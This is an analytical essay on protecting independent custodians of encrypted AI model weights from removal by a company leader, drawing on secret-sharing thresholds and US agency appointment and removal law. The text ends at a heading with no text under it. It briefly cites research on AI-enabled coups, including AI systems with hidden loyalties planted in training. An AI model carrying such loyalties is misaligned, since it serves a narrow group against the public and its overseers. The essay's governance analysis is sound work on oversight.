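# Appointment and removal protections for custodians of AI model weights

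## What a weight custodian is and how one could be replaced

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. They are the product of a company's spending on data, chips and researchers, stored in a set of files that, for a leading model, runs to terabytes. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how companies could protect these files from theft. It concentrated on the weights because whoever obtains them can skip nearly everything else involved in building a model. Building an equivalent model takes training data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing, whereas someone with a copy needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which a thief might work out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words),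 against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. Those figures are out of date, but they show how much less it costs to run a model than to train one.

A copy also frees its holder from the company's safeguards. The company can filter and log what people ask a model through its own online service. In joint guidance reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that an organisation holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. Their warning is about models whose weights anyone can download, but it also applies to a copy on an executive's private cluster.

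A weight custodian would be a person who holds one share of the key that decrypts an AI model's weights and who is not under the command of the lab leader, meaning the chief executive or small group in charge of the company. Because several custodians would each hold a share, the leader could not use or copy the encrypted weights alone. But splitting the key would achieve very little if the leader could replace custodians who refuse to cooperate with others who agree.

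### Three of five

Encryption makes the weight files unreadable without the right key, which is a long random number. The key is much smaller than the weights, so it is the natural thing to split. A method called secret sharing produces five key shares such that any three can rebuild the key and any two reveal nothing about it. This is better than cutting the key into five pieces, because losing one piece would lock the weights for good. The number of shares needed to rebuild the key is called the threshold, and this arrangement is usually written "3 of 5". After handing out the shares, the company destroys the original key.

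Suppose a company has five custodians and a threshold of three, meaning any three can release the weights. Custodians serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A lab leader who wants the weights released needs three custodians to comply. Blocking the release also takes three, because three refusals leave only two willing custodians. In general, with n custodians and a threshold of t, a release takes t custodians and a block takes n − t + 1.

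The same arithmetic gives the number of custodians a leader must replace with compliant people to overcome a refusal. If all five refuse, the leader must replace three. If four refuse, the leader must replace two, and if only three refuse, the fewest who can block, replacing one is enough. A threshold of four would help because two refusals would then be enough to block. But losing two shares, through death or a house fire, would then lock the company out of its own model permanently, whereas a 3-of-5 threshold survives the loss of two.

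To benefit from removing a custodian, the leader must fill the seat with a compliant person who holds a working share, because the threshold stays at three however few custodians remain. How a successor gets a working share depends on the mathematics of the scheme, and a designer can make that step hard.

This arrangement controls only decryption. A model that is answering customers runs decrypted on somebody's machines, and anyone who has kept an unencrypted copy can use it without the five custodians. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which sealed hardware keeps the weights hidden even while they are in use, and a custody scheme would probably need something like it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses more ambitious designs for "shared model governance", in which several parties must agree before anyone can train or run a model. One option is to split every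 parameter into shares and have the shareholders compute jointly on them; another is to run the model on numbers that stay encrypted throughout. In 2024 this was still a research problem. Splitting a key is a cruder method, but it is well established and needs little computation.

### The threat from inside the company

Work on securing weights has focused mostly on outside attackers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar treat the company's own leaders as a major part of the problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They argue that a small group, or one person, could use such AI to seize power even in an established democracy. An AI workforce might obey only its leader, or AI systems might have hidden loyalties. Exclusive access is the possibility most relevant to custodians, in which a few people might have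 sole use of AI that outclasses everyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a company's leader could gain exclusive access to its strongest models. Many employees can now use these models, including versions with few guardrails, but the company will have good reasons to tighten access as models become more dangerous. The restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Once AI systems do the research themselves, the company will no longer need to give human researchers access, and the leader may be able to conceal how capable the newest model is. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar conclude that security has to hold against even the most senior insiders. They suggest, among other measures, requiring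 permission from several people for access to guardrail-free models.

This concern depends on AI surpassing top human experts in the relevant fields, a condition the paper states openly and the systems of April 2025 did not meet. The condition now looks less remote. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, considers it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in areas such as weapons development and AI itself. For the danger from company leaders, the paper offers reasoning and invented scenarios rather than real cases.

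Custodians would address only part of the threat. A leader who plants a hidden loyalty in a model does so during training, before there are finished weights to lock. Forethought also concedes that a leader bent on power could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but replies that some are hard for one person to remove and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they saw an opening. This seems right, but it depends on removal being difficult or risky for the leader, so a custodian whom the leader can dismiss by email would do little to stop an opportunist.

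### Forethought's nine-country version

The closest thing to a worked-out custody scheme came nine months later, with countries as the custodians. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a treaty organisation, modelled on the satellite body Intelsat, that would build AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people). Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute the parts among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to decryption. In the notation above that is 6 of 9, so any four founders could block it. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's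 *An international project to develop AGI*, gives Shamir's Secret Sharing, the standard method for splitting a key, as one way to do this.

The stated purpose is to guard against the United States defecting, for instance by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Although the United States would hold 52% of the votes and host half the computing power, it could not decrypt the weights by itself. The author presents the note as work in progress and is "sure many of the specifics are wrong".

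The proposal doesn't specify who would physically hold each country's part, how that person would be appointed, how long they would serve, or who could replace them. The attached draft treaty lists the decisions that need a two-thirds vote, including releasing a model's weights and amending the treaty, but it has no clause on the encrypted parts. This omission may be tolerable between states, because the United States can pressure Japan but cannot replace it with a more agreeable country. Custodians of a private company's weights lack that protection, since whoever appointed them can probably replace them unless a rule prevents it.

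### Whether any company has done this

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have placed its weights under independent shared custody as of October 2026. The evidence for this is better for Anthropic than for the others. The security goals in its 19 October 2026 roadmap include hardening against theft, isolated computing environments and close monitoring of insiders, "both human and AI", but not outside key holders. Anthropic has also promised a policy proposal on embedded third-party evaluators, but being able to examine a model does not give an evaluator a custodian's power to withhold it. Anthropic redacts the public version of the roadmap, so an unannounced arrangement is possible. For OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, the evidence is little more than the absence of any well-known announcement.

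Companies do share control of weights among their own staff. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), the second party is a coworker. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends "least privilege", which limits access to people who need the weights for as long as they need them, with a dedicated team monitoring use. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats, for adoption within six to 12 months. Such measures hinder a rogue engineer, but they do much less to constrain a chief executive if the second authorizer and the monitoring team both work for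 that chief executive.

Two other developments could be mistaken for custody. The first is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), weights stay encrypted on a customer's machines until the hardware proves that it meets conditions the model's builder has signed. This protects the builder from its customers, but the builder still sets the conditions, so its leaders lose no power over the weights.

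The second is a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). OpenMined put an Anthropic model and the institute's secret set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer, and ran a safety test there in under two hours. Neither side saw the other's material. The trial shows that a company and an outsider can negotiate shared control. But it covered only one evaluation, and it gave nobody outside Anthropic the power to keep Anthropic from its own weights.

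### Three offices to borrow from

No one currently serves as a weight custodian, so the evidence on how to protect one has to come from older offices whose holders must also be able to refuse a powerful person. Three offices in the United States government are useful because their protections differ widely. A central bank governor helps set interest rates that a president may dislike. An independent commissioner helps run a regulatory agency, in this case the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. An inspector general investigates waste and wrongdoing inside a government department.

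| Office | Who appoints | Term | Ground for removal | Procedure for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of the Federal Reserve Board (seven seats) | President, with Senate consent | 14 years, staggered so that no more than one term ends in any two-year period | "For cause" | None in the removal clause |
| Federal Trade Commissioner (five seats, at most three from one party) | President, with Senate consent | Seven years, then until a successor takes over | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office | None in the removal clause |
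| Inspector general of a federal department | President, with Senate consent | No fixed term | None required | Written notice to both houses of Congress 30 days ahead, with detailed reasons |

The governor's row follows the banking statutes as printed by the Federal Reserve and in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. The commissioner's row follows the Federal Trade Commission Act, as printed by govinfo and in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 41*, and the last row follows the Inspector General Act of 1978, as amended. The rows reflect only the statutory text, and Supreme Court rulings of June 2026 bear on how far the clauses for governors and commissioners still bind a president.

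The president can remove governors and commissioners only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect, but their removal clauses prescribe no steps for establishing cause. The president can remove inspectors general for any reason, but must give Congress that reason a month in advance. In all three cases the president also nominates the successor, and a weight custodian has most reason to fear one person holding both powers.

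### Ways to replace an inconvenient custodian

Dismissal is only the most visible method. A lab leader who has met three refusals could try any of these:

- Dismissal: the appointing authority (whoever fills the seat) ends the custodian's appointment before the term is up.
- Suspension: the custodian keeps the title but cannot do the work, say during an investigation that nobody hurries.
- Non-renewal: the term runs out and the seat goes to someone more agreeable.
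- Forced resignation: threats, lawsuits or money persuade the custodian to leave "voluntarily".
- An acting replacement: a temporary holder takes the vacant seat without the normal appointment procedure.
- A change of the rules: whoever controls the governing documents shortens terms, adds seats or lowers the threshold.
- Going round the office: the custodians stay where they are, and the leader uses an unencrypted copy or trains a near-identical model outside the scheme.

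Several of these methods work better together. If the leader suspends one custodian and installs an acting replacement with a working share, a new person controls the seat without anyone being dismissed, so a rule that restricts only dismissal would not apply. Adding seats can be even quicker. If all five custodians refuse, but the leader can create three more seats, fill them with loyal people and have shares issued to them, the scheme becomes 3 of 8. The three newcomers can then release the key while the original five are all still in office.

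## Appointment, staggered terms and empty seats

Even if nobody can dismiss the five custodians, a lab leader refused by three of them can wait for terms to end and appoint friendlier people. How long this takes depends on how many of the seats the leader can fill and how often they fall vacant. If the wait is short, protection against dismissal does little to constrain the leader.

### Who fills the seats

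The Senate must confirm the president's nominees to all three government offices. It can't choose its own candidates, but senators can hold up a batch of nominations until the president offers names they like. *Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) describes the result at the six-seat Federal Election Commission. In 2007 Democratic senators objected to one Republican nominee, and Republicans would not let the other nominations go ahead without him. By the end of the year the commission had three temporary appointees, two members whose terms had run out, and one empty seat.

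A custody scheme could copy this arrangement by letting the lab leader nominate custodians and giving an outside body a veto. The veto would limit the leader's choices only if the leader had no power over that body. A board of directors that the leader had picked would probably confirm the leader's friends.

The Federal Trade Commission also has a party limit, under which no more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. A president can satisfy such a limit by appointing an ally from the other party. Richard Nixon, for instance, gave a seat on the Federal Communications Commission to James Quello, a Democrat who had donated $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) tested whether such appointments were typical, using campaign donations to estimate the politics of 578 people whom presidents had appointed to 23 agencies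 with party limits between 1979 and 2014. On a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), the average gap between appointees from the president's party and those from the other party was about 0.8 under Jimmy Carter and 1.9 under Barack Obama. From the mid-1990s onwards, presidents mostly gave the other party's seats to real opponents.

Donations are an imperfect guide to how someone will vote, and Feinstein and Hemel did not test whether mixed commissions made different decisions. The explanation they favour is that a party label now predicted its holder's views, because liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats had become hard to find. The party limits themselves had not become stricter. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to borrow the rule for AI custodians, who have no such label. An appointer could easily satisfy a rule that at most two custodians may own company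 stock or have worked at the company by choosing a friend who has done neither. People can also change their labels. In 2003 and 2004, two Republican members of the US Commission on Civil Rights re-registered as independents, which allowed George W. Bush to appoint two more Republicans. The Justice Department advised that only a member's affiliation at the time of the new appointment counted.

Relying on who chooses a custodian seems safer than relying on the custodian's label. Congress took this approach with the Second Bank of the United States, a central bank it chartered in 1816. According to the history in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on an attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor, the president appointed five of the bank's 25 directors and private stockholders chose the other 20. The president's five served one-year terms, so he could replace all of them every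 year and still be eight short of a majority. Andrew Jackson, who loathed the bank, had to oppose the institution itself, and vetoed the bill to extend its charter.

Today's Federal Reserve also has more than one appointer. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee, has 12 votes. The Board's seven governors hold seven, and presidents of the regional reserve banks hold the other five. Each regional bank's directors, apart from those who represent commercial banks, choose its president, subject to the governors' approval. A US president who has appointed four loyal governors therefore controls the Board but only a third of the votes on interest rates. If all five voting reserve bank presidents opposed him, he would need all seven governors. The approval requirement weakens this protection, because reserve bank presidents serve five-year terms that all end on the same day, when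 four governors could refuse to approve another term for anyone who had been difficult.

The European Central Bank spreads the power of appointment even more widely. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the leaders of the euro countries jointly appoint the six members of its Executive Board, after consulting the European Parliament and the bank's Governing Council. Those six sit on the Governing Council with the heads of the national central banks, whom each country appoints separately, so no single government can appoint close to a majority of the Council.

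If there are five custodians and three must agree, a leader who fills two seats has not appointed a majority but needs only one of the other three custodians to give way. Suppose each custodian appointed by someone else has a one-in-five chance of yielding to pressure, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them yield is then 49% (1 − 0.8³) if the leader fills two seats, 18% if the leader fills one and needs two of the other four, and about 6% if the leader fills none and needs three of the five. The one-in-five figure is invented, and real decisions would not be independent because a leader would press everyone at once. But the leader's share of the appointments clearly matters a great deal, even when it is well short of a majority.

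### How long it takes to fill a majority

If a body has n seats with T-year terms that end at even intervals, one seat opens every T/n years. Someone who fills every vacancy and needs m seats has to wait between (m − 1) × T/n and m × T/n years, depending on how soon the first term ends.

The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats with staggered 14-year terms, so a seat opens every two years. A president needs six to eight years to appoint a majority of four, which is more than one presidential term and up to two full terms. A custodian seat opens every year, so a leader who fills every vacancy has three friendly custodians after two to three years.

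Feinstein and Hemel use the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has as many members as the custodians and the same term length. Its five members serve five-year terms, one of which ends each June. If Donald Trump had inherited five Democrats in January 2017 and waited for their terms to end, he would have had a majority in June 2019, after 29 months.

| Body | Seats and terms | Seats one person fills | Time to fill a majority if nobody leaves early |
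|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 seats, 14 years | All, with Senate consent | 6 to 8 years |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 seats, 7 years | All, with Senate consent | About 3 to 4 years |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 5 seats, 5 years | All, with Senate consent | 2 to 3 years |
| Second Bank of the United States | 25 seats, 1 year | 5 | Never |
| Custodians, if the leader fills every seat | 5 seats, 5 years | All | 2 to 3 years |
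| Custodians, if the leader fills two seats | 5 seats, 5 years | 2 | Never |

These times assume that the newcomer starts with no allies on the body. Allies shorten the wait, which is why Feinstein and Hemel argue that a party limit can speed up a takeover. The limit guarantees that a new president inherits at most three opponents on a five-seat commission, so the majority can change when the first of them leaves. Likewise, when only three custodians refuse, one vacancy among them is enough to change the majority. That vacancy could come within weeks and would come within three years at the latest.

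If the five custodians served ten-year terms, an appointer would need longer, four to six years, to fill enough seats to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold to four under the present terms would add one year, but would risk the lockout described above if two shares were lost.

The arithmetic also holds only if someone other than the leader chose the first five custodians. Devins and Lewis point out that a president who is in office when a commission is created can fill all its seats at once, and that fixed and staggered terms then keep those appointees in office into the next presidency. A lab leader who picked the founding custodians would start with a majority, and staggering would protect that majority from anyone who later wanted to restore the balance.

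Whether two to three years is a long time depends on how fast AI advances. In its 2026 roadmap, Anthropic treats automated or greatly accelerated research as plausible from early 2027. A leader who began replacing custodians in late 2026 would not have a majority until late 2028 at the earliest. By then newer models would probably have overtaken the one the custodians had refused to release, so for a leader who wanted that model immediately, the delay would have nearly the same effect as a permanent refusal.

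But a leader can start replacing custodians before they have refused anything. Seats fall vacant every year, and few people would object to a routine appointment while everyone is on good terms. After three years, the leader has appointed a majority whose independence has never been tested. The delay that staggered terms provide therefore runs from the leader's first appointment, which may come well before any model worth fighting over exists. This is a reason to let the leader fill only a small share of the seats and not to rely on slow turnover alone.

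### What early departures do

Members often leave before their terms end, which lets the appointing authority fill their seats early. Devins and Lewis studied the effect of these departures at 12 US commissions from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's. The data did not support their expectation that high turnover would keep fixed terms from constraining presidents much. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority of a commission's members, and in about a tenth of cases they never did, mostly because the presidency was cut short. After the White House changed parties, presidents got a majority from their own party sooner, in 13 to 14 months. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that follows federal appointments, Democrats had a majority at only one independent agency a hundred days into Joe Biden's term.

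Over the decades, commissioners have come to serve more of their terms. Between 1930 and 1980 the average commissioner left nine to 17 months early, but under George W. Bush the average was only two months. After a change of party in the White House, commissioners from the new president's party left about 11 months early, while those from the other party left only about four and a half months early. Devins and Lewis think the opponents stayed because they knew the new president would choose their successors. This is encouraging for custody, since a custodian who distrusts the leader would have the same reason to stay.

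The Federal Reserve is a less encouraging example, because few governors serve their full fourteen-year terms. If they all did, a president would need six to eight years to appoint four of the seven, but Biden took less than three. He appointed Lisa Cook, Philip Jefferson and Michael Barr to the Board in 2022 and Adriana Kugler in 2023, and three of the four took seats whose previous holders had left early. Cook's seat had belonged to Janet Yellen, who left in 2018 with about six years of her term remaining. If governors stay for an average of seven years, a seat opens about once a year and a president can appoint a majority in three to four years. If custodians stayed for an average of four years instead of five, 1.25 seats would open each year, and a leader who filled them all would have appointed three custodians after roughly 1.6 to 2.4 years.

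A custodian would probably find it easier to serve a full term than a governor does. The post could be part-time, with little to do in most years, so someone with another career could hold it for five years without much sacrifice. The rules should also say how long a replacement serves. At the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission, someone who replaces a member who leaves early serves only the rest of that term. Cook served the last two years of Yellen's term before starting her own full term, which runs to 2038. If each replacement custodian got a new five-year term, a run of resignations could leave several terms ending together, and the leader could fill all those seats at once.

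None of this proves that commissioners who are slow to replace are independent. Devins and Lewis (2008) argued that a president who finally gets a majority on a commission has more influence over it than earlier presidents had, because members of the same party now agree with each other more. In *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023), they were more sceptical. Using their 2014 and 2020 surveys of 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives, they concluded that staggered terms, party balance and limits on removal neither shield agencies from presidential control nor make them nonpartisan or expert.

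The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one measured how long it takes to change who sits on a commission, while the later one asked officials how their agencies work. Opinion surveys are weak evidence about any particular dispute, but they can capture influence that a count of seats would miss. For example, presidents can gain control of an agency by naming its chair or by leaving seats empty. A custodian who only approves or refuses the release of a key share offers fewer such openings than a commissioner who helps run an agency. So the delay that Devins and Lewis measured in 2008 probably applies to custody better than their later pessimism does. This would be less true if the leader could appoint a chief custodian who decided when the others met or what they were told.

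### Reappointment and holdover

Someone who can serve a second term has a reason to please whoever decides on it. Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board serve a single, non-renewable eight-year term. A Federal Reserve governor who has served a full 14-year term cannot be reappointed, but one who has only completed a predecessor's term can be, as Cook was. The Federal Reserve chair, however, serves a renewable four-year term, so a governor who hopes to become or remain chair still has a reason to please the president.

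Renewable terms would let the leader capture the custodians sooner. One term ends each year, so some custodian always has less than a year left. Suppose the leader has already filled two seats, which takes one to two years. The custodian whose term ends next can then keep the job by agreeing to release the key. This gives the leader a third custodian up to a year sooner than waiting to replace one.

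The usual objection to single terms is that they lose experience. This matters for a central bank, where judgment about the economy takes years to build, but much less for a custodian whose main duties are to keep a share safe and decide when to use it. A greater weakness is that a leader who cannot offer reappointment could still offer a departing custodian a consultancy or a seat on another board. Single terms would therefore need a ban on payments from the company for some years afterwards. They should also be in the rules from the beginning, because a limit introduced later can be used to remove sitting members, as the parent company of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's showed.

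A holdover rule addresses a different problem by keeping a seat filled when the appointing authority lets a term run out and appoints nobody. Federal trade commissioners may stay until a successor arrives. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, lets its members stay for up to a year. A quarter of the commissioners who left during George W. Bush's first term had used such rules to stay past the end of their terms.

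A holdover provision keeps a seat filled only if the member is willing to stay. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) describes how Raymond Limon, a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, retired on the last day of his term in February 2025, although the law allowed him to stay another year. President Trump had moved to remove a second member that month. By March the board had one member left and could no longer decide cases.

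Custodians in holdover have no fixed term, so a leader who fills the seat can end their service on any day by naming a successor. This gives the leader much the same influence over them as a renewable term would. Where the leader nominates and an outside body consents, the leader could also keep a friendly custodian in place indefinitely by never nominating anyone else. A one-year limit on holdover, as at the Merit Systems Protection Board, seems a reasonable compromise, provided that someone other than the leader chooses the successor. After that year the seat should fall vacant.

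### What an empty seat does

Most boards can act only with a quorum, a minimum number of members taking part. Under common law, the judge-made rules that apply when a statute is silent, a majority of the members is a quorum and a majority of those present can decide. On a five-seat board, three members can meet and two can carry the vote. Bednar and Phillips compared the rules of 76 US commissions and found that almost half had no quorum or voting rules in their founding statutes. Many of these had written their own, generally so they could keep working while seats were empty.

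In 2025, during the first six months of Trump's second term, at least six bodies lost their quorums, in many cases because he had removed members. They included the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Election Commission. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump did not plan to appoint any Democrats to bodies of this kind. Piper counted the results before the Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026 in *Dismantling Independence*, a study for the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on federal management. The Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats to boards with party limits, and nine boards had no opposition members. One of the nine was the Federal Trade Commission. This didn't break its party limit, which stops a president from giving his own party a fourth seat but doesn't require him to fill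 the other two.

The quorum requirement at the Merit Systems Protection Board did not change, and without enough members the board stopped deciding cases for months while the administration was dismissing thousands of federal employees. Those employees could not go straight to court, because a federal appeals court had held in 2021 that employees must go through the board first. The board had no quorum then either, in a gap that lasted five years, and the court called this a "temporary circumstance". While the board could not decide cases, the dismissals stood, which favoured the president, who had helped to empty the seats.

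The Consumer Product Safety Commission shows what happens when the quorum can fall. Congress designed it for five members. Trump removed its three Democrats in May 2025, which left two Republicans. The commission's statute lets two members act as a quorum for six months after vacancies reduce it to two. Then one of the Republicans resigned. According to Piper, the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, now holds the commission's full decision-making authority. He has issued safety standards, settled with companies and changed how the commission weighs costs against benefits, without having to persuade or outvote any other members.

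### A rule for empty custodians' seats

Employers and officials carry on without a labour board that stops working, but if the custodians stop working, the weights stay locked. A leader who wants the weights therefore gains nothing from an empty seat, unless vacancies also reduce the number of custodians needed for a release.

That number could easily fall if the rules required a majority of the custodians then serving. This majority is three when all five seats are full, but it drops to two once two seats are empty.

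| Custodians in office | Needed for a release if the threshold stays at three | Refusals that block a release if the threshold stays at three | Needed for a release under a majority-of-those-serving rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | No release possible | None needed | 2 |
| 1 | No release possible | None needed | 1 |

A leader with two allies and three opponents among the five custodians can win a vote under the majority rule without appointing anyone. If two opponents leave and nobody replaces them, his two allies outvote the remaining opponent. Under a fixed threshold of three, he would still be one custodian short.

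A release should always require three custodians, an empty seat should count as a refusal, and nobody should be allowed to lower the threshold because seats are empty. Secret sharing enforces part of this, since two shares are useless whatever the company's rules on majorities. But the company could issue new shares with a lower threshold if its rules allowed it, so the written rules have to set the same threshold. They should also forbid acting custodians; presidents have often filled vacant inspector general posts with acting officials.

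Even with this rule, a leader who fills every vacancy gets a majority in two to three years. But the rule prevents the leader from getting one sooner by driving opponents out and leaving their seats empty. To gain from a departure, the leader has to fill the seat, and the appointment rules can make that depend on someone else.

The drawback is that vacancies can cause deadlock. Each one makes a release harder for everyone, including a company with a good reason to ask. With two empty seats, any remaining custodian can block a release, and with three, nobody can release the weights. A model already running for customers would keep running, but the company could be unable to restore it after a data centre failure or move it to new machines.

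How often the body would lack a quorum depends on how quickly its seats are filled. Devins and Lewis found an average of 0.76 vacancies per commission when a new president took over from the other party. On a five-seat body, that would leave each seat empty about 15% of the time. If vacancies arose independently, at least three of the five seats would be empty about 2.7% of the time, or some ten days a year. In practice, vacancies tend to cluster, particularly if someone is causing them, so the risk would be much higher in a serious dispute. The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm the nominees of two presidents, one from each party.

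A fixed threshold also gives power to people other than the leader. Once two seats were empty, one stubborn or corrupt custodian could demand concessions in return for cooperating. An outside body with a veto over appointments could lock the weights by rejecting every nominee. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) similarly notes that Congress could write quorum requirements into law, which would let the Senate prevent a quorum by withholding its consent to nominees. It adds that such requirements may significantly reduce an agency's ability to act quickly, or at all.

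Filling seats faster would reduce this problem. The outside appointers could name reserve custodians in advance, in a fixed order, so that a death or resignation leaves a seat empty for days instead of months. If an appointer missed a deadline, say 60 days, the choice could pass to another body outside the leader's control. A year of holdover would cover ordinary delays. These measures would make a long deadlock unlikely, but they can't rule one out. A company that has lost access to its own model for months will be under great pressure to bypass its custodians.

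## For-cause clauses and the fall of the independent commissioner

With staggered terms, a lab leader needs two to three years to fill three of the five custodians' seats, provided the sitting custodians stay until their terms end. If the leader can dismiss them at will, meaning for any reason or none, the leader can empty all three seats at once despite the staggered terms. The usual protection against this is a for-cause clause, which allows removal only on grounds such as misconduct.

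Congress first used the standard American wording for for-cause clauses in 1887, for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. It repeated the wording in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members the president could remove only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*, Congress has given for-cause protection to the leaders of more than two dozen multi-member agencies. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the FTC's clause was unconstitutional.

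### What the wording requires

To remove someone under this clause, a president must point to something wrong with how that person did the job. Roughly, inefficiency means doing it badly, neglect of duty means not doing it, and malfeasance means wrongdoing in office, such as taking a bribe. Disliking a commissioner's votes is not a ground, because an honest, hard-working commissioner can still oppose the president on every question. The two presidents whose firings of trade commissioners reached the Supreme Court did not try to meet the test. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey in a one-line letter that gave no cause. In 2025 Donald Trump told two commissioners that their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

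A for-cause clause is meant to influence decisions long before anyone is dismissed. The justices who heard Humphrey's case thought it obvious that a person who holds office at someone else's pleasure can't be relied on to resist that person's will. In early 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to send major regulations to the White House budget office for review before adopting them. As the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) points out, the president can now enforce that requirement by removing an agency head who refuses. He probably won't have to do so often, because other agency heads will know that they could be removed too.

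Custom can protect a commission's independence even without a written clause. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in his concurring opinion that the laws for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain no removal protection, yet those commissions had generally acted independently anyway. Presidents and courts had mostly assumed that the members were protected. A weight custodian would hold a new kind of office with no such custom, so the written rule would matter more.

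The standard wording would also need changing. A custodian's refusal to release the key is the equivalent of a policy disagreement. A leader could call six months of refusals "inefficiency", or call withholding a key share "neglect of duty", and either charge would sound plausible to someone who wanted to believe it. The rules should therefore state that an honest decision to release or refuse is never a ground for removal, however mistaken it seems. The grounds could instead be failures such as losing a share through carelessness, taking money from an interested party, or not answering requests at all. The clause would still offer little protection if the leader alone judged whether a ground existed, a problem that arose in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*.

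### From Myers to Humphrey's Executor

An 1876 US law required the president to get the Senate's consent before removing a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his lost pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court ruled against him. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone and must be able to remove subordinates for whom he can no longer be responsible. The 1876 law gave the Senate a veto over removals but did not limit the grounds for them, so judges have argued ever since about how much *Myers* decided.

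Humphrey's case followed nine years later. Herbert Hoover had appointed him to a seven-year term at the FTC, an agency Humphrey once called a "bureaucracy gone insane". Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal, his programme of economic reform, and asked Humphrey to resign. When he refused, Roosevelt fired him two years into the term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

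In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the justices unanimously sided with the estate. They accepted that a president could remove purely executive officers such as postmasters, but they described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" because the commission filled in the details of a general law and judged cases under it. Congress could therefore limit the president's power to remove its members.

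The estate won only money, and Roosevelt's removal of the commissioner was never reversed. A lab leader who badly wanted a model's weights would pay a dismissed custodian's fees for the remaining years, so a clause that a court enforces only with compensation would not prevent the removal.

For half a century the courts extended the 1935 ruling. *A President Unbound* (2026), an essay critical of *Slaughter* by Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of Berkeley's law school, describes two of these cases. In 1958 the justices protected a member of the War Claims Commission, which compensated people interned during the Second World War, from removal at will. The commission's statute had no removal clause, but the justices inferred the protection from its job of deciding claims on their merits. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) they upheld for-cause protection for a counsel who investigated senior officials.

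The same 1988 opinion undermined the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* by acknowledging that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least partly. In 2010 the Supreme Court began striking down removal protections that differed from the FTC's, and in 2020 it struck down one for an agency with a single director. By the start of Trump's second term the 1935 ruling still stood, but it applied mostly to commissions that closely resembled the FTC.

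### The firing of Rebecca Slaughter

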